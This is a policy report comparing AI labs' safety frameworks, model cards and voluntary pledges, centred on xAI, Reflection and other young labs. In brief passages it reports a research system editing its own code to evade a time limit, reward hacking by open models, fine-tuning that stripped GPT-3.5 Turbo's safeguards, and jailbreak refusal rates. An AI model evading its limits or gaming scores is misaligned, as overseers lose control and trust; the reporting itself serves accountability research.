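California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The version of its framework that xAI (2025) wrote to comply is dated 30 December 2025, two days earlier.

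That version had two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

The first condition is reasonable, although it depends on how hard the questions are and how cleverly the testers ask them. The second is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that a tendency to lie under pressure has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned model.

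The xAI (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, replaced both conditions with a general procedure. It covers four kinds of risk, taken from the EU code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; and large-scale harm from manipulation. For each, xAI collects outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and may carry out smaller ones when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when a new use makes the model riskier.

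xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is stricter than the December text, in which xAI allowed that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh a risk that a test had found. The June text also improves on cyber attacks. In December, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional. Six months later it counts cyber attacks among its main risks and lists filters and monitoring as protections. Its security plans now consider thieves backed by a state, whereas in December it claimed only to be secure against non-state ones.

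But xAI hasn't publicly defined "acceptable". The June framework has no numerical limits and doesn't name the tests xAI will use, though the December one named several. It mentions "risk tiers" without describing them. xAI assigns "risk owners" to reduce risks and watch for incidents, but no named person, committee or board decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The June framework also omits the December section on what xAI might publish, which included reviews of whether it was following its own framework and figures on how much of its code its models write.

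The Commission may have numbers that the public doesn't, because the EU code lets companies give regulators a full framework and publish a shorter one. That would satisfy a regulator, but customers, rivals and researchers still couldn't tell whether xAI had kept its commitments.

Some kinds of abuse fall outside the framework. Wiggers mentioned a report that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. This seriously harms the women but doesn't obviously belong to any of the framework's four categories.

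### Safety documents for recent models

xAI became faster after Grok 4. It released xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) with the model on 17 November 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, it already reported tests for harmful manipulation, which the December framework had not listed as a risk of its own.

Grok 4.5 was a step back, because SpaceXAI launched it on 8 July 2026 but dated its model card 14 July. Park (2026) complained in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, an article on a minor trade site, that the launch had no safety documents. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), California now requires developers to post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, so the delay matters more than it would have a year earlier. If the card is that report, it was six days late. The company expected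 to offer Grok 4.5 in the EU in mid-July, so the card may have been on time there.

The card has fourteen pages of results on coding, engineering, office work and search, and eight pages on safety. SpaceXAI reports that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests, which means failure rates of 2.1% and 3.3%, both below the old limit of 5%. The comparison is rough because the questions come from a different internal test, but xAI doesn't appear to have dropped the limit because the model would have exceeded it.

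The honesty result is harder to interpret. Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases on a modified version of MASK, which no longer counts answers where the model is obviously playing a role. SpaceXAI calls the figure a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", whereas in December honesty on MASK was a condition of release.

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 in the EU on 12 August and published its model card the same day. *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) claims that the model's dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry is below the thresholds in the company's framework, but it cites the June text, which gives no thresholds. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert average that xAI had quoted in 2025. If that score is below a private threshold, the threshold is very high. The score is more than four times the 15% limit in the 2025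 draft, but that figure was only an example and may have been meant for a model with its safeguards on, so the comparison doesn't show that xAI has raised its limit. Outsiders can't determine whether it has without a published number.

In its favour, SpaceXAI reported some results that had got worse. On StrongREJECT, a set of attacks meant to get past a model's refusals, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 3.9% of cases, up from 1.5%. Five days after publication, the company corrected four sets of results and listed the changes. It also gave a version without safeguards to outside evaluators, whom it doesn't name, and says they confirmed its findings on cyber attacks.

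Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the company claims record scores for blocking malicious requests on two tests. SpaceXAI owns the first, HackerBench. LatchBio, an outside company, runs the second, which covers biology, and has published its methods and each model's scores, so that claim is easier to check. Deutscher doesn't mention a model card, though there may have been one.

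### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Seoul text contains eight commitments. The table compares them with what xAI has published, using the June 2026 framework where it applies.

| Seoul commitment | What xAI has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Promises assessment throughout a model's life; has published test results since August 2025 | Mostly kept |
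| 2. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | Example figures in February 2025; two real limits by December 2025; none in the current public text | Not kept in public |
| 3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Describes refusal training, instructions to the model, filters and protection of model weights | Kept on paper |
| 4. Say what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, and don't develop or release a model whose risks it can't reduce | Will proceed only if risks are "acceptable", which it doesn't define | Kept in wording only |
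| 5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Has added tests and outside evaluators; doesn't disclose spending or staff | Hard to judge |
| 6. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Has "risk owners", but names nobody with power to stop a release | Partly kept |
| 7. Be open with the public about how it carries out the commitments | Publishes frameworks and cards; the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 came after release | Partly kept, often late |
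| 8. Explain how outsiders take part | Named four expert bodies in December 2025 and none in June 2026; LatchBio tests its models | Partly kept |

The second commitment matters most, because the third and fourth depend on it. A promise not to release a model above a threshold restrains a company only if the company sets the threshold before seeing the results.

### Musk on slowing down

Fortune notes that Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and has repeatedly called for regulation. In March 2023, he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. In 2024, he supported SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of California's current law. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

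Musk took a similar line in September 2026. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development, Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Nine days after the essay, his company released Grok 4.7. That was 40 days after Grok 4.6, which had come 35 days after Grok 4.5, so the pace had barely changed. Someone can favour a limit on everyone and refuse to stop alone without being a hypocrite. But a general slowdown would also help a company that is catching up, and Anthropic's best model was ahead on most of the coding tests in the Grok 4.6 card.

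Musk has also proposed that labs test each other's models. The public could learn more from this than from a company's own model card, because a rival has a strong incentive to find faults. But a rival may also exaggerate what it finds, and a lab may not want to show a competitor an unreleased model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. Musk could start doing the same with Grok as soon as one other lab agreed.

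He signed the Accord eight days after the release of Grok 4.7. The Accord calls for controls and audits but not a slower pace, so a company can comply fully and keep releasing a model every five or six weeks.

### Two readings of the record

Critics say xAI signs commitments readily but is late to meet them. It had nearly nine months to prepare a framework and brought a draft to Paris, then missed its own deadline and released Grok 4 with no report. The documents it later published left out important details. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that xAI said it had filters against chemical and biological weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked. The post calls xAI's safeguard claims dubious.

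xAI's defenders can answer that it has joined more agreements over time, including two that involve a government testing body or regulator. Its delays have shrunk, from 42 days for Grok 4 to six for Grok 4.5 and none for Grok 4.6. Incumbents have been late as well. Google took about three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and the same forum post found that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, although it credited OpenAI and Anthropic with reasonable plans and evidence.

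Some of the dispute is about what counts as safe. SpaceXAI considers a model that refuses useful biological work as serious a risk as one that helps someone malicious, because refusals can slow doctors and researchers trying to detect an outbreak. A company that believes this will release models with fewer restrictions, and critics may take that for carelessness. The two errors don't seem equally bad when the worst case is a pandemic, but the argument deserves serious consideration.

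The dates suggest another explanation, that xAI responds to laws more than to promises. It published its first full framework less than three weeks after the EU's duties began, its second two days before California's law took effect, and its third a month before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The deadline it missed by months was self-imposed. One exception is the Grok 4.5 card, which seems to have been late under California's law. If this explanation is right, xAI's later record is weak evidence of whether a newcomer will keep a purely voluntary promise.

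The strongest evidence that xAI didn't sign only for show would be if it delayed a model because a test result had crossed a limit, and lost customers as a result. The published frameworks and model cards describe no such case. Short of that, xAI could publish its thresholds before it tests the next Grok, so that outsiders could see whether it kept to them or moved them when a model came close.

The Accord offers an earlier test, since xAI is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The defence will look much stronger if xAI names the auditor, gives it access before the next release and lets it publish unfavourable findings. An unnamed auditor that confirms xAI's own results would add little to the Grok 4.6 card.

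## How have Thinking Machines, Reflection and other young labs treated shared pledges?

Thinking Machines and Reflection have signed none of the shared safety agreements, but neither seems to have said that it refused to. Meta, by contrast, said it rejected the EU code, and xAI said it rejected two of the code's three chapters. A lab can also be missing from an agreement because nobody invited it, as may have happened with the Accord, or because it had no model for the agreement to cover.

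Several of the gaps probably exist because the labs had no model at the time. Neither lab had a general-purpose model of its own when companies signed the EU code in August 2025, and Reflection announced its first model six days after the Accord.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a fairer test, because both labs had released models by then. The Call was open to newcomers, and four civil-society groups also signed it, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Companies don't seem to have needed to attend the meeting to sign, since ten signed and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) counts executives from only seven among the participants. But the Call is only a month old, which is not long for a small company to decide on a text it may have first seen in the news.

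### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it signed the White House and Seoul commitments. When she unveiled Thinking Machines in February 2025, the lab made three safety promises of its own. It would prevent misuse of its released models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, share its methods for building safe systems with the industry, and help outside researchers by publishing code, data and descriptions of how its models should behave.

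The White House commitments also included sharing safety methods, so the lab's aims overlap with what the incumbents had already promised. But the lab set no thresholds or dates, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken any of the three.

Thinking Machines' first product was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The customer supplies the examples and the training instructions, Thinking Machines runs the computers, and the customer can download the result. When Tinker opened in October 2025, it worked with open models from other companies, including Meta and Alibaba.

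Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples. Thinking Machines at first vetted applicants for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, and said automated checks for misuse would come later. It dropped the waiting list two months after the launch, so protection now depends mostly on how good those checks are.

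The shared agreements don't deal well with a service like Thinking Machines' Tinker, because they mostly concern a developer's own models. Suppose a customer uses Tinker to train a Meta model to stop refusing harmful requests. Meta tested the original model, the customer chose the training data, and Thinking Machines supplied the computing power, so each could say that the dangerous version was someone else's model.

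The lab's own models, Inkling and Inkling 2 Small, followed in 2026. Exame's *Beam, o “DeepSeek do Ocidente* (2026) lists Thinking Machines among the Western makers of open models, along with Meta, Mistral and Nvidia. It is unclear how far the lab tested Inkling for misuse. The promise to prevent misuse is harder to keep for a downloadable model, because its maker cannot monitor its use once people have downloaded it.

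### Reflection AI

Reflection has signed none of the shared pledges, but it has a safety framework and has published test results for its only general-purpose model. Those results seem to have come late.

Reflection AI made its case for open models in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025), the essay that announced its $2 billion funding round. The company argues that although the internet and Linux are open, and the ideas behind today's AI spread because researchers published them, a few closed labs now control the frontier. It wants outsiders to be able to find risks, devise fixes and hold developers to account. Its chief executive has also made a commercial case for openness. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," he said when the company unveiled Beam, as Constantin reports.

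In the essay, Reflection criticised "a handful of companies making decisions behind closed doors". The essay appeared a year before the Accord and doesn't reject any agreement, but this criticism could easily describe the Accord and may explain why Reflection is not eager to join such a group. In the same essay, Reflection accepted that open models carry risks of their own and promised to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

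Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026, while testers were still looking for dangerous behaviour. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) explains that the company had trained a separate model for safety and alignment from the same starting point, then merged the two by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. Reflection planned to publish its safety results with the model's weights and to release the safety tests it had built.

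The weights came out on 16 October. Deutscher reports that they came with tools that measure how a user's changes affect Beam's safeguards. A developer who fine-tunes Beam on medical records, for example, can check whether it has also become more willing to help with a cyber attack. The tools don't stop a user from deliberately removing the safeguards.

Reflection's report on the risk tests is dated 5 November, 20 days after it released Beam's weights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). The tests, which outside evaluators helped with, covered weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Reflection rated Beam's added risk as "limited" in all four categories it assessed. If this is the report it had promised to publish with the weights, it was late. Lateness is worse for an open model than for a closed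 one, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. xAI published the card for Grok 4 after 42 days, but it could still have withdrawn the model if readers had found something alarming.

Reflection's framework makes open release the default but allows the company to withhold a model if its risks are severe and irreversible, Broadband Breakfast reports. The company already restricts Laser, a separate tool for testing cyber defences, to organisations it has vetted.

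Much of the usual safety framework doesn't fit a developer that publishes its model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that every policy it examined promised stronger protection against theft of the weights as a model becomes more dangerous. That protection is no use once the weights are public, so the decision to publish them depends entirely on the tests before release and on what "severe" means.

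Like Reflection, other AI providers use such words. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the provider would tolerate. It also found thresholds that relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria.

The Paris Call poses a similar problem. Developers who signed it promised, according to ABC Color, to set up ways of interrupting their systems. Reflection can't switch off a model running on someone else's computers, which would be a legitimate reason not to sign. But Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs signed, and they have published weights too. Either they read the promise as covering only the services they run themselves, or they didn't worry much about the wording.

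In Europe, Reflection probably couldn't say that Beam is too small for these agreements. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Beam's initial training used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision common in training, and large runs typically achieve around 40% of that. This gives a total of about 1.4 × 10²⁵ before the reinforcement learning. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but Beam is probably above the European threshold and below California's, which is ten times higher.

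The EU AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Rachel Appleton, who now leads Reflection's government relations for the Americas, called this "a fairly narrow exception in the end" when she worked at Anthropic, according to Broadband Breakfast. European law may therefore constrain Reflection more than any pledge it has not signed would.

### What happened to the pledges of labs that signed

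Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call, but it appears to have missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, even though its own government hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

Mistral faced no obvious consequences. The organisers left any follow-up on the frameworks out of the summit programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. Mistral later signed the EU code, so it now has to keep the kind of framework it had promised at Seoul, and the Commission can inspect it.

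The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and gave it a failing grade. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and such an index relies heavily on what companies disclose publicly, so a firm that reports mainly to regulators will do badly in it. Even so, Mistral's last place is hard to reconcile with its having signed three shared pledges.

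Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, did better on the one thing that is easy to check, publishing a framework in February 2025, in time for the summit. The framework is mostly about risks to business customers and has much less on catastrophes than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Cohere can argue that this reflects how people use its models, but the Seoul text was about severe risks.

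The start-up Magic published a safety policy in July 2024, when it had no widely used model. It promised to have proper tests for dangerous capabilities ready by the time its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. If the tests weren't ready by then, it would stop developing the models until they were. This is a more definite promise than most incumbents have made. Other companies' models passed 50% long ago, but Magic still has no widely used model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it ever had to act on its policy.

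Inflection's safety pledges outlasted its work on frontier models. The company had already signed the White House commitments, and it signed the Seoul commitments two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff. It then turned to business software and stopped competing to build the most capable models.

Pledges apply to companies, so Inflection's no longer covered the researchers who left it for Microsoft. This did little harm because Microsoft had signed the same two pledges. If they had joined a new lab instead, as many researchers have since, Inflection would still be listed as a signatory to both, but neither would cover its former staff.

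Zhipu, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai, also appears to have missed the Seoul deadline for a framework. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so it is unlikely to be invited to any American-led agreement. Its founder, Jie Tang, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI, but he signed as an individual, so his signature does not commit the company.

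A recent comparison suggests that a company's signature at Seoul reveals little about how its models behave. The start-up Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Nvidia and Z.ai had signed at Seoul, but Moonshot hadn't. The Seoul text doesn't mention reward hacking, so the results don't show a broken promise, but the list of signatories wouldn't have helped a customer pick a well-behaved model.

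It is too early to judge Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, or Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models. Each signed the Paris Call in November. They can't yet publish evaluation results in the standard format it describes because the signatories haven't agreed on one. The commitment also requires more of Sakana than of Black Forest Labs. Sakana builds systems that do scientific research with little supervision, and in 2024 one of them edited its own code to get around a time limit, so tests for loss of control are relevant to its work. Image models can do plenty of harm, for instance through faked nudes, but they are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or to escape their makers' control.

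### Why some young labs sign

Government invitations seem to explain the signatures best. In June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed AI with company executives in Évian. SecurityWeek lists the heads of Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain) among those present. The six include one company from each G7 country except the United States, and all of them signed the Paris Call five months later.

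At least three of the six labs, and probably four, signed a text that their own governments hadn't. Among their governments, only France and Canada are on the official list of signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as a signatory, but ABC Color mentions it only as a participant. Meta didn't sign, although its chief AI officer was also at Évian.

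For some labs, the host government is also an investor or a customer. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the Paris Call, Global News reports. France and Germany plan to use software from Mistral and SAP in their public administrations, and Mistral's chief executive expects "several hundred million euros" in revenue from the partnership, according to French Tech Journal. Either lab would find it awkward to turn down a declaration that its investor or customer was promoting, particularly one with no penalties.

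Reflection has an agreement to explore work with the US Department of Energy, and it took part in an American-brokered deal to build AI in South Korea, as The Straits Times reports. Despite these government ties, it has signed none of the shared pledges, most likely because its government partners never asked it to. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call, and the Accord involved only the guests at one lunch.

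Customer demand is a weaker explanation for which labs sign. A bank or ministry that buys a model wants reassurance about it, which may be why Cohere and Mistral sign so readily. But Reflection, which Exame reports is seeking the same buyers, has offered them a framework and test results without a pledge. A test report is probably more useful than a pledge to a buyer that wants to run the model on its own computers.

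Founders' opinions are even less useful for predicting whether a lab will sign. Mistral and Reflection make similar arguments for open models, and in 2023 Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. Mistral has since signed three agreements, while Reflection has signed none.

All of this rests on very few companies. The same group of governments chose the six labs from Évian, so they are closer to one case than six. Only two labs here have released models and signed nothing, and both are American, so we can't separate the effect of their nationality from that of their age or their business. The lists also don't show which companies declined an invitation. The organisers of the Paris Call could fix part of this by publishing the names of the companies they approached.

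## Do newcomers keep safety commitments less well than incumbents?

Newcomers probably keep safety commitments less well than incumbents, but the evidence is thin. Several groups have scored AI companies on a common scale, and the companies founded in 2023 tend to score near the bottom. But the scores mostly measure what companies publish, and the comparison changes a lot depending on how one groups the companies. The scores also leave out nearly all the newcomers that have signed no safety agreements.

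### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies that signed the Biden-era commitments. It turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models and whether it limits which staff can access the model weights. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

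The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 23% and most scored zero.

A company could keep a promise and still score zero, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some high marks are also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or images to watermark.

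The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before scoring. They suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. The gap doesn't show that newer companies do worse, because the later signers weren't younger. They included IBM, which dates from 1911, while Anthropic was two years old when it signed in the first round.

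The table divides the same sixteen companies in five ways. The averages by signing round and by Frontier Model Forum membership come directly from the study, and the other three rows are calculated from its score for each company.

| Grouping | Average | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Round of signing | July 2023 (7 companies): 69.0% | September 2023 (8 companies): 44.6% |
| Founded before 2015, or in 2015 or later | Older (10): 53.3% | Younger (6): 53.3% |
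| Founded before 2019, or in 2019 or later | Older (12): 54.7% | Younger (4): 49.2% |
| Market value | Six largest: 57.8% | Other ten: 50.7% |
| Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 | Members (6): 74.4% | Others (10): 40.7% |

If the cutoff between older and younger companies is 2015, age makes no difference to scores. If the cutoff is 2019, OpenAI and Scale AI join the older group, and the younger companies score five points lower. Size doesn't explain much either. The six largest companies by market value also had the most revenue, so the study can't separate the two factors, but together they account for only seven points. Apple and Nvidia, two of the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13.3% and 50%.

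Forum membership matters far more than age, and members score higher than non-members in both age groups. Among members, the two younger companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) averaged 81.7% and the four older ones 70.8%. Among non-members, the younger companies averaged 39.2% and the older ones 41.7%. Part of the gap between members and non-members is circular, because companies earned the point for one of the 30 questions largely by belonging to the Forum. Without that question, the gap only shrinks from 34 points to 32.

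The most likely explanation is a difference in business models. Forum members train frontier models, while Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir mainly sell software and services that use AI. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to secure model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. Inflection fits this explanation too. It signed in the first round but scored only 36.7%, and by the end of 2024 it had stopped trying to build frontier models.

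None of these rows compares entrants with incumbents, because xAI never signed the White House commitments and the later labs didn't exist yet. So this study, the most careful of its kind, can't show that entrants comply less. It does show that a young company could score well.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments give a better comparison, because the signatories include companies founded in 2023 and all of them promised the same kind of document. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories just after the February 2025 deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise, and six got an F. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-. The ten included the newcomers xAI and Mistral but also Meta, so failure was not limited to newcomers.

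By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and twelve had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Three of the seven signatories founded in 2021 or later had published (Anthropic, Magic and xAI), compared with nine of the thirteen older ones. The gap by nationality was wider. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published, compared with three of the nine from other countries.

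Within each group, older companies were still somewhat more likely to have published a framework. Among American companies, six of the seven older ones had published one, compared with three of the four young ones. Elsewhere, three of the six older companies had, compared with none of the three young ones. These numbers are very small, and the one young American company without a framework, Inflection, no longer had much need of one.

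METR also checked each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a testing schedule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had all nine, as did G42, which few people would consider a leader in safety. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Nvidia and Naver five each, and Cohere four.

On this count, xAI did worse than the big American incumbents but better than Nvidia, which is thirty years older. xAI's framework had no conditions for halting development, no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and no testing schedule. In its favour, METR noted that xAI and Magic relied on numerical tests more than most of the other companies.

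Counting elements is a crude method, though. xAI's June 2026 framework would probably gain two elements, for its yearly assessments and its conditions for halting development, and might lose one for its missing thresholds. It could therefore score higher than the previous version even though it is harder to check.

The incumbents' frameworks do not set a high standard either. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score only 54%, which is triple the current median.

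### The AI Safety Index

The worst results for newcomers come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very advanced AI), governance and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is its average across the six areas, on the American grade scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

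| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | no |

The three lowest-scoring companies are the three founded in 2023. They average 0.48, while the four American incumbents average 2.07. In scoring the companies, the experts considered how models performed on safety tests and how companies had responded to serious incidents, as well as paperwork.

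Still, other things could explain much of it. None of the three answered the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about them. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Alibaba is much older and richer than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, but its score is closer to xAI's than to Meta's. And some indicators record whether a company has signed the Seoul commitments or the EU code, so a lab that signs nothing loses marks for that alone. DeepSeek never made the Seoul commitments, so its F can't mean that it broke them.

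The gap is also less clear for current harms, the area that depends least on companies' own reports. Meta got a D-, the same as DeepSeek and below Alibaba and Z.ai, which each got a C-. xAI and Mistral each got an F.

The ranking can also change quickly. In the previous edition, from December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, both with a D, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. By July, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Neither company's status as a newcomer or incumbent had changed, so something else must have changed their rankings. xAI's failure to answer the survey may have contributed. Evidence collection also ended on 3 June, before xAI's current framework took effect.

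Established companies sometimes decline to answer as well. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers thirteen developers, six of which didn't submit a report, so researchers prepared one for each of them. The six included xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, but also Anthropic, which had the best score in the AI Safety Index, and Alibaba. Two much smaller companies that sell to businesses, AI21 Labs and Writer, did submit reports.

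### What incumbents have failed to disclose

Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was similar to OpenAI's delay with its deep research tool, which launched on 2 February 2025 and got its safety report on 25 February. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI's delay was 42 days for Grok 4, about twice as long as Google's or OpenAI's, but only six days for Grok 4.5.

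A more serious accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own framework, and treats the release as an evasion of the rules. OpenAI disagreed, saying it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods.

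Outsiders could argue over whether OpenAI broke its commitment only because OpenAI had written down a classification and what should follow from it. Nobody could accuse xAI of the same breach under its June 2026 framework, because that framework doesn't describe its risk tiers. Any count of broken promises will therefore be unfair to companies that make specific ones. Most of those companies are incumbents, so a count would probably make newcomers look better than they are.

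The AI Safety Index also criticizes incumbents on other grounds. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, and the experts want the company to assess the risks of internal use before that use begins rather than afterwards. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but has enforced an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. All four American incumbents in the index have also weakened their promises to pause.

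Sometimes a company and its assessors disagree about what it promised. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the White House commitment on sharing information. Wang and colleagues credited that material as public reporting, and gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared more than it had disclosed publicly. Anthropic makes such disputes easier to settle by keeping a public page that matches each commitment to what the company has done.

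### How much the data can support

It is fair to conclude that companies founded in 2023 disclose less about safety than the leading American incumbents, and that some have been slower to produce what they promised. The data don't establish that newcomers in general keep their commitments less well. That claim rests mainly on xAI, which has improved under legal pressure, and Mistral, which does badly on nearly every measure. Two companies are too few to show whether the cause is being new, a small safety staff, a founder's attitude or, in Mistral's case, giving a regulator documents that the public never sees.

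xAI would look better if the companies were compared at the same age. Anthropic published its first framework about two and a half years after its founding, and xAI finished its own in slightly less time. OpenAI took eight years. But xAI had other companies' frameworks to copy, and it had promised to publish one by a fixed date.

The largest gap in the data is the newest labs, since none of these projects scored Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence or Reflection. The White House study and the Seoul tracker covered only signatories, and METR compared only the frameworks of companies that had published one by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute mostly chose companies with leading models on a public ranking in April 2026, which also leaves out labs that have released nothing. If the labs that avoid commitments are also the least careful, the existing scores make newcomers look better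 than they are. If those labs are merely small and busy, the scores may not be useful for judging them.

Reflection would now be easy to add, since it has a framework, a released model and a report on its risk tests. For the other labs, it would help even to list when each company made each promise, when the promise was due and when the company kept it. The list could also show when each frontier model and its safety report came out. Most of these dates are public, and someone could probably compile them in a week or two.

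## Do safety commitments reach a lab that releases nothing?

A lab that has signed no safety agreements and releases no models has very few safety duties, however capable its model is. Signing the Seoul commitments or the Accord would add several more, because parts of both cover training as well as release. At present the question mainly concerns Safe Superintelligence, which has signed none of the agreements and has never released a model.

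### The straight shot

Safe Superintelligence calls itself a *straight-shot lab* because it aims directly for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). In its founding statement of June 2024, it announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, and says its business model protects this work from short-term commercial pressure. Singh reports that the same goal was still on the company's website in October 2026.

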